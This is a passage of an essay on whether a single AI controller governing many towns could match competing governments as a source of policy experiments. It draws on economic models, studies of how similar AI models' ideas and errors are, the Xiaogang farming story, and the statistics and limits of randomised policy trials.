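An AI controller might be that much better at designing policies, but it would hardly need to be, because the simulation doesn't require the twenty jurisdictions to be independent. A controller that told twenty districts to draw their own versions and move halfway towards the best would get the same 11.90. It could probably beat that by ordering them to copy faster, since slower copying reduces the gains. It might also copy more intelligently than legislatures sometimes do. Strumpf mentions that ten states copied California's Fair Trade Law of 1931 word for word, including two serious typographical errors.

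This assumes that the versions one controller tries in twenty districts would differ from each other as much as those of twenty separate governments. The simulation draws every version independently, but a single designer may overlook the same things in all of them.

The value of variety also depends on the problem. *Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions* (Kollman, Miller and Page, 2000) uses mathematical and computer models to study organisations whose subunits search for solutions in parallel. In these models, the benefits of parallel search rose and then fell as problems became harder. The central organisation is assumed to be better at solving problems than the subunits, so it does best working alone on very easy and very hard problems, while parallel search does better on those in between. The centre also organises the parallel search and makes the subunits adopt better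 solutions when they find them, so this kind of federation is already quite similar to the thousand towns.

Fewer problems might be better left to local search if the controller is a very capable AI, but it would still have to wait for a trial when nobody has the relevant facts yet.

### Who gets the risky experiments?

A controller that can run more experiments may also run too many. Cai and Treisman modelled this for democracies with three districts and two periods. Each policy succeeds or fails, and in the second period any district can adopt one that succeeded in the first. Under decentralisation each district elects its own government, while under centralisation two candidates compete nationally and each proposes a policy for every district.

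Suppose a district gains 1 in each of two equally weighted periods if a policy succeeds and loses 2 in total if it fails, and a policy that works in one district works equally well in the others. A district thinking only of itself will run a trial if the chance of success is at least one half. For three districts together, one trial is worthwhile if the chance is at least one third, because the other two can use the result. When the chance is between one third and one half, local governments turn down experiments that would be good for the country.

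A national candidate has the opposite problem, an incentive to propose too many trials. Suppose there are three districts, and one candidate proposes no trials while the other proposes a trial in a single district. The two districts without the trial would learn from it without bearing the risk, so they vote for the second candidate, who wins by two to one. This works even if the chance of success is one in ten and the district with the trial will almost certainly suffer. Candidates who need only a majority can therefore impose the risk of trials on everyone else. In the equilibrium of Cai and Treisman's model, the central government runs one trial on average even when the odds of success are so poor that it should run none.

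The same electoral incentives sometimes produce too little experimentation. Even when all three districts should experiment to have the best chance of finding a policy that works, a candidate may do better by promising to exempt one, so that its voters can benefit from any discovery without taking the risk. The centre still nearly always runs at least as many trials as local governments would.

The difference widens as the number of districts grows. Under decentralisation, when districts are unsure whether others will experiment, the expected number of trials approaches a fixed limit, while under centralisation, competition between candidates pushes it towards half the districts. In a country with a thousand towns, that could mean about 500 trials, many in towns that would have refused them.

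A single controller has no election to win, so it doesn't need to experiment on one half of the country to win votes in the other. But if it gives less weight to some places, such as poor towns or towns that give it trouble, it will still prefer to run risky experiments there. Cai and Treisman thought that preventing such experiments might be one real benefit of decentralisation. They pointed out that American colonists attacked the Stamp Act, a tax imposed from London, as a "dangerous innovation".

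A single controller can also choose a better set of trials. If one untested policy looks more promising than the rest, self-interested districts may all try it and neglect the others, even though some have a reasonable chance of success. A controller would try the favourite in one place and the others elsewhere. When the choice is a number, such as a speed limit, it can spread the trials across the range so that researchers can see how accidents change with speed, whereas local governments may cluster around a few values. Local governments may also keep a successful method secret, because voters compare them with their neighbours and sharing it would help the neighbours catch up. A controller should find it easier to get the details from its own towns, at least if it doesn't rank their officials against one another.

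Cai and Treisman also questioned whether decentralised countries innovate more. Among the 30 mostly rich countries then in the OECD, the United States was 23rd to pass national laws on old-age pensions, disability and survivors' benefits. It would rank only about 18th even if counted from the first state laws, around 1920. In Canada, Saskatchewan is famous for pioneering public health insurance in the late 1940s, but the federal government had already tried to introduce it twice. During the Depression, the courts ruled that the matter belonged to the provinces, and in 1945 the provinces would not agree. Saskatchewan went first partly because provinces had been able to block the federal government.

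These comparisons are suggestive at best. A country may adopt pensions late because its voters don't want them, and a policy adopted early may be a bad one. But the comparisons do show that successful local experiments are poor evidence for decentralisation unless we also count the central experiments that local governments blocked.

### Experiments that are useless to the neighbours

Governments decide which policies to test as well as how many, and rivals may deliberately choose tests that are less useful to others. Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, modelled this with two districts that prefer somewhat different policies. For example, one might want a more redistributive health reform than the other. Each district chooses a type of policy, represented as a point on a line, and then decides whether to pay for an experiment that might make the policy work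 better. Finally, it can keep its own policy or switch to its neighbour's. The further a policy is from a district's ideal, the less the district benefits from it.

Both districts would gain if each tested a policy a little closer to the other's taste. Each would like its own policy slightly less, but if one experiment failed and the other succeeded, the district whose experiment failed could switch to a policy closer to its taste. But when districts with fairly similar tastes are left to themselves, each chooses a policy more extreme than it wants, so that its neighbour will be reluctant to copy it and will have to run its own experiment.

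The effect can be large. In Callander and Harstad's numerical example, an experiment succeeds one time in three, running one lowers a district's payoff by 0.25, and the loss from an unsuitable policy rises with the square of its distance from the district's ideal. If the districts' ideal policies are 0.3 apart, the model's formulas imply that they should test policies about 0.17 apart. As rivals they test policies about 0.83 apart, and the expected payoff to each falls from 0.29 to 0.18. More similar districts end up further from the best choice, because they have more to gain from free-riding. Rivals whose ideal policies are 0.5 apart can each test their own ideal.

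There is little direct evidence that governments do this. A state that chooses an extreme policy probably has voters or activists who want it, and it would be odd for a legislature to pass a law it disliked just to get the state next door to do more research. But a milder version is plausible, because a government with no stake in its neighbours' results has no reason to pick an experiment they could learn from.

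Callander and Harstad's remedy is a tournament between policies. The districts experiment first, and then a central government imposes one of the two policies on both. If only one experiment succeeded, it picks that policy. Otherwise it picks the policy closer to the views of the national median voter, the person with half the electorate on either side. The winning district's only prize is keeping its own policy, while the loser must adopt the winner's. Fear of losing can make districts experiment harder and choose policies with wider appeal. In the numerical example, the tournament reduces the distance between the tested policies from 0.83 to about 0.56 and raises each district's payoff from 0.18 to 0.21.

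With two districts, the tournament can beat decentralisation only when an experiment is more likely to fail than to succeed. If both experiments succeed, forcing everybody onto one policy is wasteful, because each district would be happier with its own. The tournament gets worse as districts are added, because somebody else will probably succeed, and a district that succeeds too may have to give up its own policy. Decentralisation is always better once the number of districts reaches one divided by the probability of success. If an experiment has a one-in-three chance, three districts are enough. With a thousand towns, the tournament could help only if each experiment had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of success.

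Payments can do better, because if districts must pay to copy a neighbour's successful policy, each has a reason to design one worth copying. Callander and Harstad found that the right payment leads independent districts to the best possible outcome, which a tournament that ends in uniformity never reaches. Like Strumpf's taxes, such payments would let rival governments get most of what a controller offers while staying independent. No such market in laws exists, perhaps because it is easy to copy a law and deny having done so.

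A benevolent controller needs neither device. Callander and Harstad acknowledged that a benevolent and powerful centre could achieve the best outcome by telling each district when to experiment and with what. They modelled a "clumsy" central government because earlier economists had done so and because real centres are often weak when experiments begin. In the example, a benevolent and powerful controller would get the full 0.29 for each district.

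Callander told Andrews (2015), who wrote about the research for Stanford's business school, that an all-powerful central government "isn't a good idea because states usually have good information about what works". He preferred something like what happened with health insurance, where Massachusetts tried a scheme and Congress later built the Affordable Care Act on elements of it. His objection doesn't follow from the model, in which districts have no private knowledge of what works. It is essentially Hayek's objection, and it would count against Strumpf's free controller too.

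A centre that has imposed the winning policy also has less reason to keep looking for a better one. In an early draft of the paper, Callander and Harstad (2012) suggested that policy on an issue tends to stagnate after centralisation, until the centre runs out of ideas and hands the issue back. Their example was American welfare policy in the 1990s. They offered this as a conjecture, since their model covers only one cycle. A controller could keep a few towns experimenting permanently, but it would have to choose to do so while its existing policy seemed to be working.

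### One payoff that everyone agrees on

All five models make the controller's job easier by giving it a score that is hard to dispute and giving nobody anything to gain from faking a result. Strumpf assumes that everyone knows what each region did and what it got, and that the centre adds up the payoffs. In Cai and Treisman's model, everyone in a district wants the same thing. In the 100-period simulation, one version of each policy is best for every jurisdiction, and all of them can see which it is. Kollman and colleagues study how well organisations solve a problem, so they have to assume that what counts as solving it is settled. Callander and Harstad let districts want different things, but everybody knows how far apart their preferences are and agrees on whether an experiment succeeded.

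Strumpf's example can show how much depends on whether the controller's score matches residents' welfare. In the version with an expected loss of 0.25, the free controller expected to gain 0.06 from running one trial and using the result in both regions. Suppose θ is the controller's own score for the policy, and the policy's value to residents is a separate quantity with the same average and spread. The controller still adopts the policy whenever its score looks good, so by its own score it expects to gain 0.06 whatever the correlation between the two. Residents expect the same gain if the correlation is perfect. They expect to lose from the experiment if it falls below about 0.87, and at 0.5 their expected loss is about 0.17.

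## Would one designer think of enough different policies?

A trial can only test a policy that somebody has proposed, and one designer's proposals probably won't be as independent as those in the 100-period simulation. If the designer misunderstands what makes landlords build, all its housing laws may share the mistake, and comparing them with one another won't reveal it.

### Why fifty proposals can be worth four

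Suppose the quality of proposed policies follows a bell curve, and that trials always identify the best proposal. If the proposals are independent, the best of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of fifty will be 2.25 above it.

Proposals from a single source tend to resemble one another. If every pair has the same correlation ρ, we can write the quality of proposal *i* as

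*X*ᵢ = √ρ *Z* + √(1 − ρ) *E*ᵢ

where *Z* and the *E*ᵢ are independent draws from the standard bell curve. *Z* is the same for all the designer's proposals and stands for whatever it gets right or wrong every time, while *E*ᵢ belongs to one proposal only. Trying more proposals can turn up a larger *E*ᵢ but does nothing about *Z*. Since *Z* averages zero, the expected quality of the best proposal is √(1 − ρ) times what independent proposals would give.

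| Number of proposals | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

If the correlation between proposals is 0.8, fifty proposals do about as well as four independent ones. Matching ten independent ones would take roughly 2,000 proposals, so even a thousand towns would not be enough.

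Relying on one source is also riskier. The best of fifty proposals with a correlation of 0.8 has about a one in seven chance of being worse than an average policy, which happens when *Z* is bad. With ten independent proposals, the chance is one in 1,024, because all ten would have to be below average.

Two things weaken this calculation as an argument against the controller. First, a better designer's proposals would be better on average, and an advantage of about half a standard deviation would let the best of its fifty correlated proposals match the best of ten independent ones. Second, rival governments aren't independent either, since they copy each other's laws and take ready-made bills from the same organisations. If their proposals have a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten would be expected to score 1.09 standard deviations above the mean, hardly better than the best of the controller's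 fifty. A lot therefore depends on how similar an AI designer's proposals would be.

### How alike are the ideas of AI systems?

The evidence concerns metaphors, products and exam questions rather than laws. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They scored how similar the responses were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1 and unrelated texts close to 0. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

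Those figures exaggerate the problem. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two answers to the same request will look fairly similar. Pairs that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity between 20% and 32% of the time. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 604 of the 750 responses compared time to a river, but a few compared it to a glacier or a calligrapher. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows whether they would do it less often than the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers, but suspected that most of them came from language models.

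Product ideas are a closer match to policy, because a company that collects them mainly cares about the best one. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' ideas for new products costing under $50 with ideas from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When the ideas were ranked by how likely customers said they were to buy each product, GPT-4's were seven times as likely as the students' to reach the top 10%. They were also less varied, scoring 0.585 for diversity (one minus the average similarity) against the students' 0.773. So at least for cheap products that customers could easily imagine buying, GPT-4's ideas were better on average, which can make up for ideas being correlated.

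Some obvious ways of getting more variety backfired. When the researchers told a later model, GPT-4o, to make its ideas bolder, diversity fell from 0.679 to 0.575. Many of the bolder products were scented. Diversity was lowest, at 0.452, when they asked for one idea at a time in separate sessions. A controller that asked a separate copy of the same AI in each town for a law might therefore get less variety than one that asked a single copy for a thousand laws.

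Newer models may not solve this. Terwiesch and colleagues found that most later models produced more varied ideas than GPT-4. But *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 and found that different companies' models were becoming more alike. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between their answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. The drop was much smaller on ordinary requests, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both findings can be true, because each model can produce more varied ideas while the models' ideas overlap more with each other. Models may also favour the same kinds of solution. In the tests for *IDEAFix* (2026), ideas from different models leaned heavily towards digital technology, which would be a drawback in designing housing policy.

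Models also make the same mistakes, which is more worrying than sharing metaphors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at how 71 models answered multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) puts the rate of agreement on wrong answers at 87%.

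### What the mathematics results show

However, AI systems made major advances in mathematics in autumn 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did much more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced it with the company's internal models, as djbinder (2026) reported in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

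One of the 2026 results shows that people's ideas can be highly correlated too. In the 1960s, Paul Erdős and two colleagues made a conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. An amateur gave it to ChatGPT, which proved it. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that the people who had looked at it "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". According to Physics World, they had all started from Erdős's framing in terms of probability, while the model took another route and proved the conjecture in less than a page.

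So one AI designer can add a lot of variety to a population of human designers, even if its own ideas are rather alike. That doesn't mean it could replace them. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), found a favourite trick of his in "deeply creative" solutions to two OpenAI problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. Using the trick in both places was imaginative, but the model drew on papers that Sauer and two other mathematicians had written for their own reasons.

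Mathematics also has a fast and reliable way to tell whether an idea works, which policy lacks. A formal proof, written in a programming language such as Lean, breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that the result then doesn't depend on expertise or persuasion. With a checker, a designer can make a huge number of attempts, and a strange idea has as good a chance as a conventional one. That many attempts can make up for a lot of correlation between proposals. The best of a million proposals with a correlation of 0.8 would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean, nearly as good as the best of fifty independent ones. But a controller can't check a million housing laws, because each check requires a town and several years, and people may still disagree about whether the law worked.

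Even in mathematics, people did some work that the checker could not do, such as choosing the problems. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, described the new method as finding a problem that a well-regarded mathematician had liked enough to publicise, and pasting it in. Somebody also has to make sure that the computer is checking the right claim. TheHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mastodon, quoted a count by the mathematics blog Xena, which found that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily think that the main result had been checked.

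Much of a lawmaker's job is noticing that something has become a problem, and people may be especially useful for this. When GPT-4o worked on problems that students had picked, the diversity of its product ideas rose from 0.679 to 0.739.

### The farmers of Xiaogang

Xiaogang, a village in the Chinese province of Anhui, began a well-known policy trial without the official permission that China's formal pilots have. In 1978, 18 households secretly agreed to divide up the collective's land. Each would farm its own plot, hand over a quota and keep some of the surplus. They expected to go to prison, and China Daily, a state newspaper, quotes their promise to raise the children of anyone jailed until those children turned 18.

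According to *The Secret Document That Transformed China*, from the American public radio station WABE, officials swore at one of the farmers and treated him as if he were on death row. But Deng Xiaoping was coming to power, and leaders who wanted to change the economy decided to present the village as a model. Household farming spread, and the central government later adopted it as national policy.

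Some of this story should be treated with caution. China Daily puts the next harvest at four times the average during the Cultural Revolution, while FEE, an American free-market organisation, says the winter harvest rose sixfold. Both have reasons to favour a large figure. The contract is now in a museum, and Chinese children learn about the village as an origin story, as WFSU (2012) reported. National crop output rose by nearly 50% between 1978 and 1987, according to The World of Chinese's *the xiaogang experiment*, but the government was also introducing other economic reforms in those years.

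Scholars also dispute that a village invented the policy and Deng then approved it. Meng accepts that it began in Xiaogang, but argues that peasants, local officials and the central authorities worked it out between them. In The East is Read's *Zhao Shukai*, the Chinese researcher Zhao Shukai argues that Deng's biographer Ezra Vogel overstated the importance of a supportive talk Deng gave in May 1980. Formal approval came only in January 1982, when a central document let farmers choose household farming.

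Even with these corrections, it is still true that farmers tried something forbidden and it later became policy. Household farming had been taboo for decades because it looked like capitalism, so officials had clearly heard of it. They needed somebody to try an idea they had already ruled out, rather than a more imaginative designer.

Xiaogang is also a difficult case for defenders of jurisdictional competition, since it happened inside a one-party state. But it was possible because that state could not see everything and its officials disagreed with each other. The monitoring that would help an AI controller run more trials would also let it find a secret contract on the day the farmers signed it. And we only know about Xiaogang because it succeeded, since villages that tried something illegal and failed aren't commemorated.

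### What happens if the controller screens every proposal?

A controller could get more variety by collecting ideas from many different AI models. When Terwiesch and colleagues pooled product ideas from four companies' models, the diversity score was 0.763, close enough to the students' 0.773 that the difference could be chance. But a controller could lose this benefit when it chose which ideas to try. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian law test, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, yet a majority vote got only 84.3% right, which was worse than the best single model. The best model could choose instead, but it can't recognize a correct answer to a question that it gets wrong itself.

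Random variation can also help if it is relevant to the problem. Asking GPT-4o to think like randomly chosen people, such as a nursing student who works night shifts, raised diversity to 0.757. Adding a random Shakespeare sonnet to the request raised it only to 0.686.

An open call for proposals would tell the controller about problems it had not noticed and give it some of the local knowledge that Hayek thought no government could collect. Even if the controller screened the proposals, it would still find policies that are hard to think of but easy to recognise as promising. Many of the mathematical results were like that. But it would reject policies it is sure are bad, and people who want their proposals accepted will soon learn not to send those in.

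Strumpf's formula shows why even a controller that understands the value of experiments would turn such policies down. When the controller was very unsure of its estimate that a policy would lose 0.25 a period, with a standard deviation of 1, the formula justified trials in about 26 of a thousand towns. If the standard deviation is only 0.1, even a conclusive trial would be worth just 0.0002 to each town in the second period. Over a thousand towns, with the same discount as before, that comes to 0.18, less than the expected loss of 0.25 from running one trial. The controller would be right to refuse by its own estimates, and if it is overconfident, it won't find out. Among rival governments, one that expects the policy to work can try it.

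The controller could guard against overconfidence by committing in advance to try a few rejected proposals, chosen by lottery. Each trial would seem wasteful to it, but together they would show how often it had rejected good proposals. It would presumably exclude proposals it considered dangerous, though, and Chinese officials in 1978 might well have considered household farming dangerous.

Protected dissent goes further, by giving towns a right to try laws that the controller has rejected. Other towns would also need the right to copy those laws. In FEE's version of the Xiaogang story, a local official promised to protect the farmers only as long as their experiment didn't spread, and on those terms only one village would have benefited. A controller with final authority could also take the right away, and it would have the most reason to do so when it was sure that a town's experiment was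 a mistake.

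## What can a randomised policy trial tell a government?

A controller has to find out which of its candidate policies work. Competing governments produce poor evidence, because states that adopt a law usually differ in other ways from states that don't. A controller can avoid this problem by using a lottery to choose which towns try each policy.

### How a lottery isolates an average effect

Suppose half of a group of towns relax their building rules, and five years later the controller compares rents. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright set out what such a comparison measures in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*. In their notation, the outcome in town *i* is

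*Y*ᵢ = *β*ᵢ*T*ᵢ + Σⱼ *γ*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ

*T*ᵢ is 1 if the town has the new rules and 0 if it doesn't. *β*ᵢ is the effect of the rules in that town, which may differ from their effect next door. The *x*s are everything else that influences rents, such as wages and the supply of land, and each *γ* is the strength of one such influence. The average rent in towns with the new rules, minus the average in the other towns, is then

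(average *β* in the towns with the new rules) + (*S*₁ − *S*₀)

where *S*₁ and *S*₀ are the average contributions of everything else in the two groups. If towns choose their own rules, *S*₁ − *S*₀ may be large, since expensive towns may be keener to build. A lottery makes it zero on average, and nobody has to know what the other influences are.

A lottery makes the groups of towns alike only on average, over all the ways it could have turned out. In the actual draw, one group may get more of the booming towns. Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on RCTs*, compare this to an archer who misses two feet to the left half the time and two feet to the right the other half, so the shots are unbiased but never hit the target. A lottery still lets researchers calculate how large their error is likely to be, and the error tends to shrink as they add towns.

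The result is also only an average. If the new rules cut rents by $100 in half the towns and raise them by $100 in the rest, the average effect is zero. The trial can't directly show how many towns the rules harmed, because nobody can observe the same town both with and without them. Researchers can estimate the effect separately for coastal and inland towns, for example, but each estimate then uses fewer towns and is less precise.

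### Why a thousand towns are better than fifty states

When a lottery assigns a policy to whole towns, each town counts as one observation, however many people live there. A trial in two cities of a million people each has only two observations, because anything else that happened in one city could explain the difference in outcomes between them.

Suppose there are *J* towns of equal size, half of them with the policy, and the outcome has a standard deviation of σ between towns. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimated effect, is then 2σ/√*J*. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, by the conventional 5% standard. For that, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so the smallest effect they can reliably detect is about

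5.6σ/√*J*

The last column of the table applies this to employment rates, assuming that they have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between towns.

| Jurisdictions in the trial | Smallest reliably detectable effect | Change in the employment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25σ | 5.0 points |
| 50 | 0.79σ | 3.2 points |
| 200 | 0.40σ | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.18σ | 0.7 points |

An effect of 0.79σ would move a state from the middle of the rankings to above nearly 80% of the others, and few laws do that. So even if all fifty American states agreed to a lottery, they would miss most of the effects that a sensible policy might have. A controller with a thousand towns could detect an effect smaller than 0.2σ.

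Small trials also exaggerate the effects they detect. If a policy's true effect is 0.2σ, a trial in fifty states produces a significant positive result only when the estimate exceeds 0.55σ, which is almost three times the true effect.

Good records make a trial more precise. If past employment rates explain three-quarters of the variation between towns, adjusting for them halves the standard deviation (σ), which improves precision as much as quadrupling the number of towns. A controller could also test several policies in the same thousand towns by running a separate lottery for each, as long as the policies don't change one another's effects.

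### Experiments run from the centre

A federation may contain thousands of towns, but its central government usually can't tell them which laws to have. *Federal Laboratories of Democracy* (Wiseman and Owen, 2018) calls randomisation generally "antithetical to federalism" because federalism exists partly to let states choose for themselves. It likens the states to a laboratory with fifty animals, no two of them alike, which a medical researcher would not want. States also often measure things differently, which makes their results harder to compare.

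The two legal scholars sorted American policy experiments by how rigorous they were and how involved the federal government was. They thought most experiments involved both levels of government and had little rigour. Their most rigorous examples had heavy federal involvement. One was Jobs-Plus, which ran from 1998 to 2003 and tried to raise employment among public housing residents. It offered them help with finding work, rent rules that let them keep more of their earnings, and support from neighbours. Cities with at least two suitable housing developments could apply to take part. A computer then randomly chose which developments would get the programme and which would serve as a comparison.

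At the four sites that ran the whole programme, Jobs-Plus raised residents' annual earnings by 16%, or about $1,300, and the effect lasted seven years. Residents also relied much less on welfare. Without a comparison group, officials would probably have credited Jobs-Plus with that too, but the researchers concluded that changes in the national economy were the more likely cause. The earnings result is impressive, though it comes from places where local officials ran the programme properly, and the organisers had favoured cities with well-managed housing authorities.

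Wiseman and Owen chose their cases to show that a federal government can run experiments, so we can't infer from them how often it does so or whether it usually does so better than states. They also noticed that federal agricultural experiments were mostly about soil conservation, and seldom about crop insurance or fertiliser subsidies, where farm lobbies have more at stake. A controller has no lobbies to fear, but it may still avoid testing the policies it most favours.

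The Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation has a much longer record. Congress created it in 2010 to test new ways of paying for health care under Medicaid and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The government can extend a successful pilot nationwide if its chief actuary certifies that this won't increase spending.

The Congressional Budget Office originally expected the centre to save money, and its 2010 method implies savings of $2.8 billion between 2011 and 2020. In 2023 the office concluded that the centre had instead cost $5.4 billion over that decade, because it spent $7.9 billion on pilots that reduced spending on care by only $2.6 billion. Of 49 pilots with published evaluations, six produced statistically significant savings, and the government approved four for expansion. *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found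 that the centre had tested 70 pilots by January 2025, but still only four had been approved.

Testing can be worthwhile even when the failure rate is high. Officials thought each of those pilots was worth trying, and without testing, a government might have imposed many of the failures on everyone. The tests are expensive, but the savings from a success can continue for decades. CBO expects approved pilots to save $6.8 billion between 2021 and 2030, and the rest to cost $8.0 billion. It also expects that at some point in that decade the centre will start saving money each year.

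The pilots' design also explains some of the disappointment. Nearly all were voluntary, so hospitals and doctors could join the ones they expected to profit from and leave if they lost money. In the 18 completed pilots that GAO examined, between 0% and 78% of the participating organisations dropped out. The centre also had to offer generous payments to attract participants. Pilots interfered with each other too, because health systems in several at once faced conflicting incentives and researchers struggled to find a comparison group that was not in any pilot.

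One of the four approved pilots was compulsory. It tied payments for home health care to quality and saved $949 million in five years. Only two of the 24 pilots running in January 2025 were compulsory, but the centre has since started others, including one on organ transplants in July 2025 and one on payments for episodes of hospital care in January 2026. A controller could make every trial compulsory, but residents' right to refuse or leave would then be a serious issue.

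Newer results are somewhat better. The agency that runs Medicare reported in *Innovation Insights* (CMS, 2026) that a pilot connecting patients to community services saved over $200 million after costs. Its *ACO REACH Improves Healthcare Quality* (2026) reports that a pilot making groups of doctors and hospitals responsible for their patients' costs improved care and reduced gross spending over four years. PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care, says early results for 2024 also point to net savings. Still, $200 million is small next to the $5.4 billion loss.

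### Do results hold elsewhere?

The savings from one of the centre's four successes seem to have disappeared when the programme expanded. Coaching people at risk of diabetes saved Medicare $2,650 per person in the first 15 months of the pilot, but a later evaluation of the national programme found no evidence of savings.

*Can Government Replicate Success?* (Butler and Muhlhausen, 2014) collects older cases like this. A job-training centre in San Jose, California, produced excellent results in a 1992 evaluation, so the federal government copied it across the country. Researchers later evaluated twelve of the copies, and none had results close to the original's. In Minneapolis, an experiment found that arresting suspects in every domestic violence case reduced later violence. Police departments elsewhere adopted the policy despite the researchers' warnings, and studies in Omaha, Milwaukee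 and Charlotte linked it to long-term increases in violence.

Pilots often have more money, better-trained staff and people who badly want the idea to succeed, and a national programme can't keep all of that. Local conditions differ too. A controller could deal with much of this by running the trial in hundreds of ordinary towns with ordinary staff, which would have been a good way to test the arrest policy.

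Published results can also overstate a policy's effect because researchers and journals favour successes. In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos studied nudges, which are small changes to how a government presents a choice, such as a reworded letter. In trials from academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two American "nudge units", covering 23 million people, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. So most of the gap was not due to scale, and a controller that published every result would avoid that part.

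DellaVigna, Kim and Linos later followed up 73 nudge trials in 30 American cities and found that the cities had adopted the tested nudge in only 27% of cases. Stronger evidence made adoption barely more likely. Cities were much more likely to adopt a nudge if they had already been sending out the letter or message that the trial changed. An AI controller could order its towns to use whatever worked.

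Deaton and Cartwright criticise the use of trials more broadly. A trial's result applies to the places in the trial, which are often the ones that were willing or convenient. To predict results elsewhere, researchers need to know why the policy worked, and most of that knowledge has to come from other methods. Deaton and Cartwright therefore reject any ranking of methods that automatically puts randomised trials first.

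Their article drew many replies. Cook (2018) largely extended their case by listing 26 assumptions that a single trial must meet to deserve "gold standard" status. Imbens was "more sanguine" about how economists use trials. Suzuki and VanderWeele objected that other methods have all the same problems and some of their own. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) had already made a similar point about applying results elsewhere, and recommended running studies, preferably randomised ones, in several settings.

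Deaton and Cartwright answered that a good trial obviously beats a bad observational study, but that each study has to be judged on its merits. A trial on the wrong population, they said, may be less useful than careful observation of the right one. Deaton later wrote in *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, published in The India Forum, that the two sides had learned from one another, "at least to an extent".

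A controller could address the complaint about unusual samples by drawing towns at random from the whole world and requiring them to take part. The trial's average would then be a fair estimate for towns in general. But Deaton and Cartwright argue that even a perfectly representative sample doesn't show what will happen when everyone gets the policy, because the causes at work can change with scale.

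### What happens when everyone gets the policy?

Their example is fertiliser. Suppose a farmer sells 100 sacks of cocoa at $10 each, and fertiliser raises the harvest by 20%. In a small trial, the farmer's income rises from $1,000 to $1,200. If every farmer uses fertiliser, the extra cocoa might push the price down to $7.50, and each farmer would then earn $900. A government that relied on the trial to raise all farmers' incomes could therefore lower them, even though the trial correctly measured the gain for the farmers who took part.

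The same thing can happen when a training course helps its graduates get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. A tax cut may also look better in a trial than it would nationwide. The New Atlantis' *Experiments in Democracy* points out that if the government cut payroll taxes in only a hundred counties, workers would pour into them.

Effects can also spill over into the comparison group. CBO cites a randomised trial of a Medicare payment reform that changed care as much for patients it didn't target as for those it did. If researchers had used the untargeted patients as the comparison group, they would have concluded that the reform did nothing. Spillovers can also exaggerate an effect. If a police crackdown drives burglars into the next town, the difference in burglaries between the two towns will be larger than the number prevented.

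*Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) notes that researchers have developed designs for this. One divides the towns into regions and uses a lottery to decide whether none, half or all of the towns in each region get the policy. Comparing the regions shows how the effect changes as more towns adopt it. A controller could do this on a scale that no federation could manage, but it would have far fewer observations, because it would be comparing regions instead of towns. If it grouped a thousand towns into twenty regions and gave the policy to all the towns in half of them, the smallest detectable effect would be 1.25σ, where σ is the standard deviation between regions. That is usually smaller than the standard deviation between towns, but the loss of precision may still be large. If a policy changes world prices or migration between continents, the whole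 world is one region, and there is no other to compare it with.

### Slow effects, bundles and constitutions

Some policies take so long to work that a short trial will miss their benefits. The Perry Preschool programme in Michigan began in the 1960s, and researchers later credited it with reducing crime and estimated that it produced $7 to $12 in benefits for every dollar spent. Nobody could have measured the effect on crime while the children were at school. The national study of Head Start, the federal preschool programme, followed children only as far as third grade, and found that almost all of the programme's modest benefits had faded by kindergarten. Head Start may well be less effective than Perry was, but that study could not have detected a later reduction in crime. A controller can use early indicators such as test scores if they predict the outcomes people want.

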